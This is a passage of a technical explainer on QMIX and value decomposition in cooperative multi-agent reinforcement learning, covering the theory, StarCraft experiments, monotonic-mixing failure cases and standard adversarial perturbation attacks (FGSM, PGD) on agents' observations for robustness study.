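# Value decomposition in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: QMIX and its vulnerability to perturbed observations

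## The setting: teams that train together and act apart

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several decision-makers, or agents, learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, list drone swarms, voltage control in power grids and traffic signals among its uses. In such systems each agent often has to act on what its own sensors report, but the designers can first train the whole team in a simulator where everything is visible. Value decomposition methods are designed for this arrangement. They estimate the team's future reward by combining separate sets of scores, one set per agent, so that each agent can later act alone. The value decomposition network (VDN) adds the scores, while QMIX, the best-known method, combines them more flexibly. With either method, each agent depends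 on its own observations, and attack experiments in a StarCraft game have shown that falsifying one agent's observations can make the whole team lose the battle.

### The decision problem

Researchers usually model the task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) describes in full. At each step, the environment is in a state s, which fully describes the situation but is hidden from the agents. Agent i receives only an observation o_i and picks an action a_i. The actions of all n agents make up the joint action **a** = (a_1, …, a_n). Together, s and **a** determine the probabilities of the next state s′ and the next observations. They also determine a single reward r, which all the agents share.

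What the team tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over time:

R_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, the value used in the StarCraft experiments described below, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

A policy is a rule that turns what an agent knows into an action. One observation can fit many states, so a good policy usually looks at the agent's whole history h_i, meaning its past observations and actions. The number of possible policies therefore grows very quickly. If two agents have two possible actions and two possible observations each, and make only four decisions, each agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 observation histories. That allows 2^15 = 32,768 policies per agent and more than a billion pairs. Practical methods therefore only approximate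 the best joint policy. Amato notes that finding it exactly takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas polynomial time is enough for a single decision-maker who sees the state.

### Learning values from experience

Value decomposition grew out of Q-learning, in which an agent learns a number Q(s, a) for each action in each state and then takes the action with the highest number. Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the agent corrects the estimate:

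Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracket is the temporal-difference error, which is the difference between the target and the old estimate. The target is a slightly better-informed estimate, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose the old estimate is 4, the reward is 1, the best next value is 5 and γ is 0.9. The target is then 5.5 and the error is 1.5. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the estimate rises to 4.15. During training the agent also sometimes takes random actions, because it would otherwise never learn the value of untried ones.

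A table of such numbers is hopeless for anything as large as a StarCraft battle. The deep version, the deep Q-network or DQN, replaces it with a neural network whose weights θ training adjusts to make the squared temporal-difference error small:

L(θ) = average of [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) ]²

Two devices keep training stable. A replay memory stores past experience, and the network trains on random samples from it because consecutive steps are too similar to train on well. A target network, an older copy of the main network with weights θ⁻, supplies the next-step values so that the target does not shift with every update. In the StarCraft experiments in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) stored the latest 5,000 episodes, sampled 32 at a time and updated the target network every 200 episodes.

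Where agents see only part of the state, the network also needs a memory. A recurrent network carries a vector of numbers from one step to the next and updates it with each observation, so the vector summarizes the history. How much this helps depends on the task. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) trained QMIX agents with and without this memory. The agents could do without it on an easy map, but it was crucial on a map where three units must keep retreating and shooting for at least 100 steps. But if someone tampers with an observation, its trace can stay in the vector and affect later choices.

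### Independent learners and central control

The simplest way to train a team is to have each agent learn separately. In independent Q-learning, each agent runs the procedure above on its own observations and the shared reward, and treats its teammates as part of the environment. But the teammates are learning too, so their behavior changes during training. For example, two agents might earn 10 if they attack the same enemy and nothing otherwise. While the teammate goes left 80% of the time, going left is worth 8 and going right is worth 2. If the teammate switches to going right 80% of the time, the values swap, although the rules of the game have not changed. Experience already in the replay memory is then out of date, because it reflects the teammate's old behavior.

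Q-learning's guarantee of convergence for a single agent does not hold in this situation. *QMIX* (2018), the conference paper that introduced the method, reports highly unstable training for independent learners and attributes it to the changing behaviour of teammates. Amato points out that even correct individual values may not be enough. If two agents do equally well by both going left or both going right, each agent's values for the two actions are tied, and it cannot tell from them which way the other will go. Still, Rashid and colleagues call independent learning a surprisingly strong baseline in practice.

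At the other extreme, a central controller could treat the team as one large agent and learn a value for every joint action. These values account for how the agents' actions combine, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with 11 actions each have 11^5 = 161,051 joint actions, and an exhaustive search must compare them all at every step. If the agents' individual best actions always formed the best joint action, the team would need to compare only 5 × 11 = 55 actions. Central control also requires every agent's observations in one place at every step, which is impossible for a team without reliable communication.

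In centralised training with decentralised execution, the learning algorithm may use the full state and the histories and actions of all agents during training, but afterwards each agent acts on its own history alone. Amato remarks that nobody has formally defined the idea, and applies the term to any method that uses information in training that is unavailable in execution. Value decomposition centres on the joint value, Q_tot, which estimates the team's return for a joint action. The method computes Q_tot from the agent utilities, Q_i(h_i, a_i), which are each agent's scores for its own actions. Rashid and colleagues stress that a utility does not by itself estimate any return.

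In QMIX, a separate mixing network combines the agents' utilities into the joint value, and the team can discard that network after training. During execution, each agent takes the action with the highest utility Q_i. Falsifying an agent's observation at that stage changes that agent's utilities and perhaps its action. This affects its teammates only through what the agent then does in the environment.

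### StarCraft as a test bed

Most of the evidence on QMIX comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which Samvelyan and colleagues built on the strategy game StarCraft II. SMAC consists of short battles, without the game's economy or base-building. Each allied unit is a separate agent, and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy units. A battle ends when all the units on one side are dead or time runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat for the allies.

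In SMAC, a unit sees only what lies within nine map units. Its observation lists the distance, relative x and y position, health, shield and unit type of each ally and enemy in that range. It also includes the last actions of visible allies and the height and walkability of eight surrounding points. SMAC divides every feature by its maximum value. A unit can't tell whether a missing teammate is dead or out of range, because neither appears in its observation. The full state, with every unit's position and features, is available only during training.

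An agent can move in four directions, stop, attack a particular enemy, or take a "no-op" action, which only dead units use. Attacks reach six map units, less than the range of sight, so units have to move into position before they fire. Rashid and colleagues describe a mask that marks which actions are currently valid for the agent.

The map 2s3z, used repeatedly in the attack literature, sets two Stalkers and three Zealots against an identical force. Stalkers shoot from a distance, while Zealots fight at close quarters and beat Stalkers there, so a good team keeps its Zealots in front to protect its Stalkers. With five enemies to attack, each agent has 4 + 1 + 1 + 5 = 11 actions, which gives the five agents the 11^5 = 161,051 joint actions mentioned above. The map is one of the easiest in SMAC, so a method that fails on it probably has a fault, but success is weak evidence that a method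 can handle harder coordination.

Agents train on a shaped reward, which rewards progress during the battle as well as victory. In the version *QMIX* describes, the team receives the damage it deals, plus 10 points per kill and 200 for killing all the enemies, and these rewards are scaled so that the maximum for an episode is about 20. Researchers mostly judge the result by win rate. Samvelyan and colleagues paused training every 10,000 steps and ran 32 test battles with random exploration switched off, so a single battle moves the win rate by about three percentage points. A team that kills four of five enemies and then dies collects a good part of the damage reward but still counts as a loss, so an attack may look mild when measured by reward and severe when measured by win rate.

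### Perturbed observations

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change δ to an agent's input, which turns the observation x into x′ = x + δ. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) uses this definition for a single agent, with an adversary that cannot change the true state. In a team, the attacker must also choose which agents to attack. Zhu and colleagues let the attacker perturb the inputs of only a limited subset of agents, the victims.

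With no limit on δ, the attacker could replace the observation entirely, so experiments cap the size of δ, as measured by a chosen norm, at a perturbation budget ε. For example, if an observation has three features, such as distance, health and shield, the change could be δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0).

- The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes: 0.03 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.07.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length: √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.
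- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change: 0.04.

This perturbation therefore fits within a budget of 0.05 under L2 and L-infinity but exceeds it under L1. The difference between the norms grows with the number of features. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.05, an attacker can shift all of 100 features by 0.05, a perturbation of size 0.5 in the L2 norm and 5 in the L1 norm. Budgets from different papers are comparable only if the norm, the scaling and the number of features match. According to *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), L-infinity is common for images and L2 is often used for physical measurements. In SMAC, a budget of 0.05 means 5% of each feature's maximum, or 0.45 map units for a distance with a maximum of nine.

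Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the victim's network weights and can compute exactly how each input feature affects the output. QMIX agents commonly share one set of weights, and an attacker who has the weights of one such agent has the weights of all of them. A black-box attacker lacks the weights, but what else it can access varies widely. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) gave their black-box attacker the training environment, so it could train a substitute policy and reuse perturbations that worked on the substitute. The attacker in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cannot access the environment, observe actions or rewards, or query the policy. In the harder of the paper's two settings, it also cannot read the observations it alters.

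The standard white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x J(θ, x, y))

Here J is a loss that measures how far the network's output is from the desired output y, and the gradient ∇_x J gives the direction in which changing each feature would raise that loss. FGSM moves every feature by the full ε in that direction. The method works because the small effects add up. If a network responds to 100 features with an average absolute weight of 0.5, an ε of 0.05 shifts the output by 100 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels because it pushes the output up about as often as down, so testing with random noise is a poor substitute for testing with an attack.

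FGSM needs one adjustment to work on a Q-network. The network chooses the highest-scoring action, and almost no tiny change of input alters that choice, so its gradient is zero. Huang and colleagues turned the action scores into probabilities with a softmax function, treated the highest-scoring action as the correct answer, and used the gradient of the resulting loss. On single-agent Atari games, an L-infinity budget of 0.001 on pixel values between 0 and 1 often cut the game score by at least half.

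Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α and after each step pulls the result back inside the budget. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give it:

x^(k+1) = Π [ x^k + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, x^k, y)) ]

Π stands for the pulling back, x^k for the input after k steps, and L for the loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that gradient-based attackers will rarely do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated worse cases could exist. Withstanding PGD is therefore a hard test of a network's robustness, but it doesn't prove that the network is robust.

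Both formulas attack one decision at a time by making the preferred action look worse at that moment, which may not do the most damage over a whole battle. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore separates these greedy attacks from learned ones, in which the attacker uses reinforcement learning to learn how to do lasting harm. It tests each kind against a single agent and against all of them.

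## Theory: how monotonic mixing lets agents choose separately

### Adding the utilities

The simplest way to get a joint value from the agents' utilities is to add them up, which is what Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, did with VDN:

Q_tot(**h**, **a**) = Q_1(h_1, a_1) + Q_2(h_2, a_2) + … + Q_n(h_n, a_n)

Here **h** stands for the histories of all n agents. Each agent's action appears in only one term, so an agent that picks its own highest-scoring action maximizes its term without changing the others. When every agent does this, the sum reaches its maximum. The agents therefore choose the same actions as a central controller that searches all joint actions for the highest sum.

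VDN addressed problems with both of the older approaches. Independent learners often receive rewards that came from a teammate's actions they couldn't see. Central learners can end up with what Sunehag and colleagues call a lazy agent. In their example, a two-player soccer team earns a reward for each goal. If one player becomes the better scorer, the other player's shots lower the team's average result, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never improves.

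A sum is a natural choice when the reward splits into one part per agent, r = r_1 + r_2. The expected return then splits too, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Agent 1's part of the return may still depend on the full state and on what agent 2 does, so VDN must also assume that agent 1's own history and action are enough to estimate it. In a StarCraft battle, the sum is only an approximation because, although the damage that each unit deals does add up, how much damage a unit will deal later depends on whether its teammates keep it alive.

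VDN needs no individual rewards. During training, it compares the sum of the agents' utilities with a target based on the team's reward and passes the error back through the sum to every agent network. If two agents' chosen actions have utilities 3 and 5 and the target is 9, the error is 1, and training pushes both utilities up equally. Because only the sum has to match the target, a single utility can't be read as a forecast of return. For example, adding 10 to all of agent 1's utilities and subtracting 10 from all of agent 2's would change neither the sums nor the agents' choices.

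### The individual-global-max property

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, gave the agreement between separate and joint choices its usual name, individual-global-max (IGM). Utilities Q_1, …, Q_n satisfy IGM for a joint value Q_tot at histories **h** if

argmax over **a** of Q_tot(**h**, **a**) = ( argmax over a_1 of Q_1(h_1, a_1), …, argmax over a_n of Q_n(h_n, a_n) )

The argmax is the action, or joint action, with the highest value. The left side is the best joint action for a controller that sees the whole table of joint values, and the right side is the actions the agents pick separately.

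A team needs this property during execution, when no agent can search the joint actions. It also helps in training, because every Q-learning update needs the value of the best next joint action. But IGM does not make the joint value accurate. If Q_tot is a poor estimate of the return, the agents will still choose the joint action it ranks highest.

### The monotonicity theorem

VDN satisfies IGM, but a plain sum is stricter than necessary. *QMIX* replaced it with a more general function of the utilities and kept one restriction, the monotonicity constraint:

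∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i

The derivative measures how quickly the joint value changes as agent i's utility rises while the state and the other utilities stay fixed. In VDN every derivative equals 1. In QMIX the derivatives can differ between agents and change with the state and the utilities, as long as none is negative. The central theorem is that this constraint guarantees IGM.

Rashid and colleagues prove the theorem by changing one agent's action at a time. Take three agents and any joint action (a_1, a_2, a_3), and let a_i* be the action with agent i's highest utility. First switch agent 1 to a_1*. Its utility rises or stays the same, and the other two utilities do not change. A function whose derivative is never negative cannot fall when its input rises, so the joint value does not fall. Switching agent 2 and then agent 3 gives the chain

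Q_tot(a_1, a_2, a_3) ≤ Q_tot(a_1*, a_2, a_3) ≤ Q_tot(a_1*, a_2*, a_3) ≤ Q_tot(a_1*, a_2*, a_3*)

The starting point could have been any joint action, so none has a higher joint value than (a_1*, a_2*, a_3*). With n agents, the chain has n steps. It relies on each agent's utility depending only on that agent's own history and action, which means a_2* still maximizes agent 2's utility after agent 1 has switched.

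The proof shows that the separate choices reach the maximum, but other joint actions may reach it too. If the derivative for agent 1 is zero, its action doesn't affect the joint value, so all its actions tie. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore write IGM with a subset sign instead of an equals sign, so that the combinations of individually best actions form a subset of the best joint actions. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026) keeps the equals sign and assumes a consistent tie-breaking rule. Under both versions, the agents choose a joint action with the highest Q_tot.

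The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose the joint values are 4 if both agents choose A, 10 if both choose B and 0 if they differ. Utilities that favour B for both agents satisfy IGM, but no monotonic function can produce these values, because agent 2's switch from A to B lowers the joint value if agent 1 chooses A and raises it if agent 1 chooses B. Later factorisations try to cover such cases. Some evidence suggests that a team can also reach IGM without a built-in constraint. *Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) studies one-step games in which the network fits every payoff exactly. It proves that when agents explore almost greedily, solutions that violate IGM are unstable and training moves away from them. Under uniformly random exploration, training does not favour solutions that satisfy IGM. QMIX's constraint holds however the agents explore, and from the first step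 of training, when the weights are still random.

### A worked example

Suppose agent 1 has utilities of 1 for action A and 3 for action B, and agent 2 has utilities of 2 for A and 5 for B. On their own, both choose B. The table shows the joint values under two mixing formulas that differ only in the sign of agent 1's weight.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | 0.5 Q_1 + 2 Q_2 − 1 | −0.5 Q_1 + 2 Q_2 − 1 |
|---|---|---|
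| A, A | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| A, B | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| B, A | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| B, B | 10.5 | 7.5 |

With positive weights, the best joint action is (B, B), which is also what the agents choose separately. If agent 1's weight is −0.5, the best joint action is (A, B), worth 8.5. Agent 1 still picks B because its own value for B is 3 and its value for A is 1, so the team gets (B, B), worth 7.5.

The −1 at the end doesn't affect the agents' choices in either column, because it shifts all four joint values equally. The sizes of the weights don't affect the choices either. In the first column, agent 2's switch from A to B adds 6 and agent 1's adds 1, but each agent would make the same choice if the weights were 0.01 and 100. But setting agent 1's weight to zero would produce a tie between (A, B) and (B, B), both worth 9.

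### The architecture

QMIX consists of agent networks, a mixing network and hypernetworks. At every step, each agent network takes in one agent's current observation and previous action, updates its recurrent memory and outputs a utility for each possible action. It needs the previous action as an input because agents sometimes act at random during training, so its utilities alone don't determine what the agent did. In the StarCraft experiments, the memory is a vector of 64 numbers, with a fully connected layer before and after it.

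Sharing one set of weights speeds up learning, but it would also make two agents with identical inputs behave identically. Each agent's input therefore includes its identity number, encoded as a row of zeros with a single 1, so that the shared network can learn different roles for different agents.

The mixing network takes one number from each agent, the utility of the action that the agent chose, and outputs the joint value. It has a hidden layer of 32 units, followed by an output layer. If **q** is the list of chosen utilities, the calculation is

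**z** = W_1(s) **q** + **b**_1(s)

Q_tot = **w**_2(s) · ELU(**z**) + b_2(s)

W_1 and **w**_2 contain the weights of the two layers, and **b**_1 and b_2 are the biases. The exponential linear unit (ELU) leaves a positive number x unchanged and turns a negative one into e^x − 1. All the weights must be non-negative, whereas the biases can have any sign. The chain rule shows why this is enough for monotonicity:

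∂Q_tot/∂Q_i = Σ_k w_2,k · ELU′(z_k) · W_1,ki

The sum runs over the 32 hidden units. ELU′, the slope of ELU, is always positive, so every term is a product of nonnegative numbers. The biases do not multiply any utility, so they cannot make a slope negative.

Hypernetworks compute the mixing network's weights and biases from the full state s at every step. Training adjusts the hypernetworks' parameters rather than the mixing weights directly. With five agents, the hypernetworks output 225 numbers for each state, made up of 5 × 32 = 160 weights for the first layer, 32 weights for the second, and 32 + 1 biases. They take the absolute value of each weight, so that −0.5 becomes 0.5, and leave the biases unchanged. In *QMIX*, the hypernetworks for the mixing weights had a single linear layer. Rashid and colleagues later gave them two layers, with 64 units in between.

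QMIX feeds the state to hypernetworks, which output the mixing network's weights. If the state instead entered the mixing network alongside the utilities, it would also pass through non-negative weights, and the joint value could never fall when a state feature rose. That would be wrong for the enemy's health, where more is worse for the team, and for a distance that is best at some middle value. The hypernetworks can depend on the state in any way, provided that the weights they output are non-negative. For instance, they can give a unit a large weight while it holds the front line and a weight near zero when it stands far from the fight.

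The agents will not have the state after training, but Amato reports that using it in training introduces no bias in value factorisation, because the state adds to the histories without replacing them and each agent still selects actions by its own utilities.

The non-negative weights are also why the mixing network uses ELU instead of the more common rectified linear unit (ReLU). ReLU outputs zero for every negative input and has zero slope there. If the utilities are negative, a hidden unit's input will be negative unless the bias offsets them. For example, with utilities of −2 and −1, weights of 0.5 and 1, and no bias, a hidden unit receives −2. ReLU would output 0 and pass no error signal back through that unit to the agents. If this happened in every hidden unit, the agent networks would learn nothing from that step. ELU outputs about −0.86 and has a slope of about 0.14, so a weaker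 signal still gets through.

### The training loop

Rashid and colleagues train all three kinds of network together, in a loop:

1. The team plays one episode. At each step, every agent takes its highest-utility action with probability 1 − ε and a random action otherwise. The exploration rate ε falls from 1 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 steps and then stays there. The mixing network plays no part in these choices.
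2. The replay memory stores the episode, including the states, observations, actions and team rewards.
3. The algorithm draws a random batch of stored episodes and runs the agent networks through each one from its first step, so that their memories build up as they did in play.
4. At each step, the mixing network combines the utilities of the actions that the agents actually took into Q_tot, with weights computed from the stored state.
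5. The algorithm computes a target for each step from the team's reward and the next step's joint value.
6. One step of gradient descent adjusts the agent networks and the hypernetworks to reduce the squared difference between Q_tot and the target.
7. At regular intervals, the target networks receive a copy of the current parameters.

The loss has the same form as that of a deep Q-network, with the joint value in place of a single agent's value:

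L(θ) = Σ [ y − Q_tot(**h**, **a**, s; θ) ]²

y = r + γ max_**a**′ Q_tot(**h**′, **a**′, s′; θ⁻)

The sum runs over the sampled steps, θ denotes the parameters of the agent networks and hypernetworks, and θ⁻ is the older copy. In their StarCraft experiments, Rashid and colleagues also used double Q-learning, in which the current networks select the next actions and the older copy evaluates them. This reduces the overestimation that arises when the same noisy estimates both select an action and evaluate it.

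Computing the maximum in the target directly would require searching every joint action. Under IGM, each agent network can instead find its own best next action, and the mixing network then combines the utilities of those actions once. On the SMAC map with the most agents, where 27 Marines have 36 actions each, the separate searches cover 972 utilities, whereas there are about 10^42 joint actions. Each additional agent multiplies the number of joint actions by 36 but adds only 36 utilities to the separate searches, which is why Rashid and colleagues describe the maximisation as linear in the number of agents.

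The mixing weights also determine how strongly each agent learns from the shared error. By the chain rule, the push on agent i's chosen utility is proportional to

( y − Q_tot ) · ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i

In the worked example, the joint value of (B, B) was 10.5. If the reward is 1, the best next joint value is 10 and γ is 0.99, the target is 10.9 and the error is 0.4. The push is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for agent 1 and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for agent 2, whereas VDN would push both utilities equally. An agent whose weight is near zero in some state learns almost nothing from what happened there. During training, each agent's utility also affects the error that all agents receive through the mixing network, so one agent's corrupted observation can disturb a teammate's learning.

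### Which value functions QMIX can represent

If every agent sees the full state, QMIX can represent any joint value that is a monotonic combination of individual utilities, according to Rashid and colleagues. For such a joint value, each agent must be able to rank its actions without knowing what its teammates are doing at that moment. If action B is better than action A for agent 1 when agent 2 attacks, B must not be worse than A when agent 2 retreats, though the size of its advantage may vary.

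VDN requires the size to stay constant as well. With two agents and two actions, a table of joint values is a sum of utilities exactly when the values of (A, A) and (B, B) have the same total as those of (A, B) and (B, A). In the first column of the worked example, both totals are 14, so VDN could represent that table too, by building the weights into the utilities. VDN cannot represent a joint attack worth more than the two separate attacks combined, but QMIX can because its hidden layer is nonlinear.

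The claim that QMIX covers every monotonic combination rests on an earlier result about networks with non-negative weights. Rashid and colleagues cite it as showing that such a network can approximate any monotonic function if it is wide enough. The mixing network they trained is more limited because it has only one hidden layer of ELU units, whose slope never decreases as their input rises. As a result, an agent's switch to a better action always adds at least as much to the joint value after a teammate has made such a switch as before.

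Suppose that one shot kills an enemy and a second shot is wasted. The joint value is 0 if neither agent fires and 1 if either or both do. This table is monotonic, but the network cannot reproduce it, because an agent's shot should add 1 when its teammate holds fire and 0 when its teammate fires. If all four joint actions count equally, the closest fit is 0.25 when neither fires, 0.75 when one does and 1.25 when both do. The agents still choose one of the best joint actions, but the training target uses the estimated maximum, which is 25% too high.

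Partial observation further narrows the range of value functions that QMIX can represent, because an agent must give the same utilities in all states that produce the same history. For example, a Stalker might see nobody in two different states. In the first, a wounded teammate is just out of sight to the left, and going left is worth 8 to the team and going right 5. In the second, an ambush is there instead, and left is worth 3 and right 6. If the Stalker's history is the same in both states, its utilities must rank left and right in the same order. If they favour left, the mixing network can fit the first state exactly. In the second, it can reduce the Stalker's weight to zero and give both actions a value of 4.5, but it cannot reverse their order, because that would require a negative weight.

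Hong, Jin and Tang (2022), in *Rethinking Individual Global Max in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this a lossy decomposition. They prove that whenever the state can change without changing an agent's local observation, there are joint value functions for which the agents' separate choices cannot always match the best joint actions. In StarCraft, they trained agents with a sight range of nine and had agents with a range of zero imitate them. They concluded that the trained agents' tactics depended on information that the imitators lacked. Any team that acts on local observations faces this loss, whatever its training method, because no agent can act on what it can't perceive. The monotonicity constraint adds an error in the estimated values. An unconstrained network that received the state as input could learn that right is worth 6 in the ambush, even though the Stalker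 could not use that information.

Such errors can also build up in training, because each target contains the next step's estimate, which contains the error of the step after that. Hong and colleagues write the total error at step t as

Error(t) = Σ_(k ≥ t) γ^(k−t) [ e_dec(k) + e_other(k) ]

where e_dec is the error from the lossy decomposition and e_other covers everything else, such as noisy inputs. With γ = 0.99, a decomposition error of 0.1 at each of 60 steps adds up to about 4.5, a large amount when the maximum reward for an episode is about 20. This is a worst case, since errors with opposite signs partly cancel. Hong and colleagues propose training agents on the full state first and having agents with local observations imitate them afterwards, which keeps the decomposition error out of the repeated updates.

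### What remains at execution

Once the team discards the mixing network and the hypernetworks, it no longer computes Q_tot. Each agent keeps only its agent network, or its own copy if the agents share one, and takes the valid action with the highest utility. It needs neither the full state nor its teammates' utilities to do this.

The mixing network's output does not influence what the agents do at execution, although researchers can keep the network to calculate joint values for analysis, and an attacker who has it can use it to look for damaging perturbations. In the worked example, the weights of 0.5 and 2 determined how much each agent learned during training, but the agents do not use them at execution. Agent 1 compares utilities of 1 and 3, and agent 2 compares utilities of 2 and 5. A false observation can change an agent's action at a given step only by changing which of its own utilities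 is highest.

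## Experiments without an attacker: small games and StarCraft battles

### Two steps, two tables

Games small enough to write out show most clearly whether QMIX's extra flexibility over VDN changes what the agents do. Rashid and colleagues devised one for two agents. In the first step, agent 1's action alone determines which payoff table the team plays next. If agent 1 chooses A, the team earns 7 whatever the agents do in the second step. If it chooses B, the team earns 8 when both agents then choose B, 1 when only one does and 0 when neither does.

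They trained both methods for 5,000 episodes with entirely random actions and showed every agent the full state, so neither poor exploration nor missing information could explain an error. For the table that follows B, the methods learned these joint values:

| Joint action | Payoff | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
| A, B | 1 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| B, A | 1 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| B, B | 8 | 6.51 | 8.00 |

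VDN's learned values came close to −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5, the best fit a sum can achieve. Agents with these values would still choose (B, B) in the second step if agent 1 picked B in the first. But with a discount factor of 0.99, picking A first is worth 0.99 × 7 = 6.93 to agent 1, while VDN's target for B is only about 0.99 × 6.51 = 6.44. Agent 1 therefore picks A, and the team earns 7. Under QMIX, A is worth 6.93 and B is worth 7.92, so agent 1 picks B and the team earns 8.

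Independent Q-learning and a version of QMIX with a linear mixing network also earned 7. A version whose mixing weights did not depend on the state still earned 8, so the nonlinearity accounted for the higher reward in this game.

Rashid and colleagues then generated random one-step payoff tables for two to four agents with two to four actions each. The best payoff was always 10, and the others fell between 0 and 10. QMIX estimated the best value, which the training target depends on, much more accurately than VDN.

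### When the best action depends on the partner

If the 0 in the table above becomes a 2, the payoffs are no longer monotonic. An agent should now play A if its partner plays A (for a payoff of 2 instead of 1) and B if its partner plays B (8 instead of 1). A monotonic joint value has to rank the two actions the same way whatever the partner plays. The closest fit in squared error keeps the 8 and replaces each of the other three payoffs with their average, 4/3. QMIX gets three of the four values wrong, but the agents still choose the best joint action.

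Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) study this kind of fit in general in *Weighted QMIX*. They describe QMIX as computing its targets and then finding the monotonic table with the smallest squared error over all joint actions. One of their examples gives a reward of 1 when two agents choose the same action and 0 when they don't. Two monotonic tables fit this game equally well. One values (A, A) at 1 and every other joint action at 1/3, and the other does the same for (B, B). Either way, QMIX gives one of two equally good joint actions a third of the other's value. They also prove that, if the mixing function can be any monotonic function, a fit that correctly ranks the best joint action first gives that action its exact value.

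The fit can also rank the wrong joint action first. In an example from Tao and colleagues, two agents have three actions each, and A is excellent if both choose it and terrible otherwise:

| Joint action | Payoff | Best monotonic fit | Best fit that ranks (A, A) first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 8 | −8 | 8 |
| A with B or C (four cells) | −12 | −8 | −5 |
| B, B | 3 | 1 | −5 |
| B, C and C, B | 0 | 1 | −5 |
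| C, C | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| Mean squared error | | 36.2 | 45.6 |

To rank (A, A) first, a monotonic table must place A above B and C for each agent, whatever the partner does. The table would then have to give (A, B), which has a reward of −12, at least as high a value as (B, B), which has a reward of 3. Flattening the differences among the other eight cells would add more error than underestimating (A, A), so QMIX selects (C, C), which has a reward of 5.

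Averaging over the partner's actions gives the same answer more quickly. If the partner chooses each action a third of the time, A earns (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.3 on average, B earns −3 and C earns −2.3. VDN ranks the actions exactly by this average, as long as the agents explore independently. The average is only a guide to QMIX's ranking, because QMIX's fit compares whole tables.

*Weighted QMIX* illustrates the failure with a simpler table from Son and colleagues, in which every joint action without A has a reward of 0. But the fit it gives for QMIX is mistaken. That fit assigns −12 to every joint action that includes A, for a total squared error of 400. Assigning 8 to (A, A) and −6 to everything else gives an error of 288 and ranks the right action first. Trained networks do fail on such tables, though. When Hu and colleagues trained QMIX with mostly greedy exploration on a version with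 12 in place of 8, it learned −12 for (A, A) and about 0 for the joint actions without A.

The difference arises because training weights each joint action by how often the agents try it. Once both agents mostly choose B or C, an agent that tries A almost always does so while its partner chooses B or C, and earns −12.

The predator-prey task, a common test of coordination, shows how much this depends on exploration. Eight predators chase eight prey on a grid, and each predator has six actions, one of which is to capture. Two predators that capture the same prey together earn 10, while one that tries alone incurs a penalty for the team. Suppose two predators have cornered a prey, the penalty is 2, and the partner tries to capture with probability p. Capturing then earns 10p − 2(1 − p) on average and any other action earns −2p, so capturing is better if p is above 1/7. A partner that acts entirely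 at random tries to capture with probability 1/6, which is above this threshold. A partner that tries to capture only when exploring, and explores 5% of the time, does so with probability 0.8%. With a penalty of 5, the threshold rises to 1/4, and even a fully random partner tries to capture too rarely.

Tao and colleagues found the same pattern in the full task. With the usual 50,000-step exploration schedule, QMIX failed at a penalty of 2. At the same penalty, it learned to capture when the agents acted at random throughout training, or when exploration was reduced over a million steps instead. Neither change helped at a penalty of 5. The full task has eight moving agents, so the two-agent thresholds are only a rough explanation.

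In all of these QMIX fits, the largest errors are on joint actions that the agents do not choose. In Tao and colleagues' table, the fit is off by 16 on the best joint action and exact on the chosen one. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, QMIX was off by 24 on the best joint action and almost exact on the chosen one. Estimating how much an agent's wrong action would lower the team's return therefore relies on the trained mixing network's least reliable values.

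### Repairs for non-monotonic payoffs

Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic mixing network and changes how much each joint action counts in the loss:

L = Σ w(s, **a**) [ Q_tot(s, **a**) − y ]²

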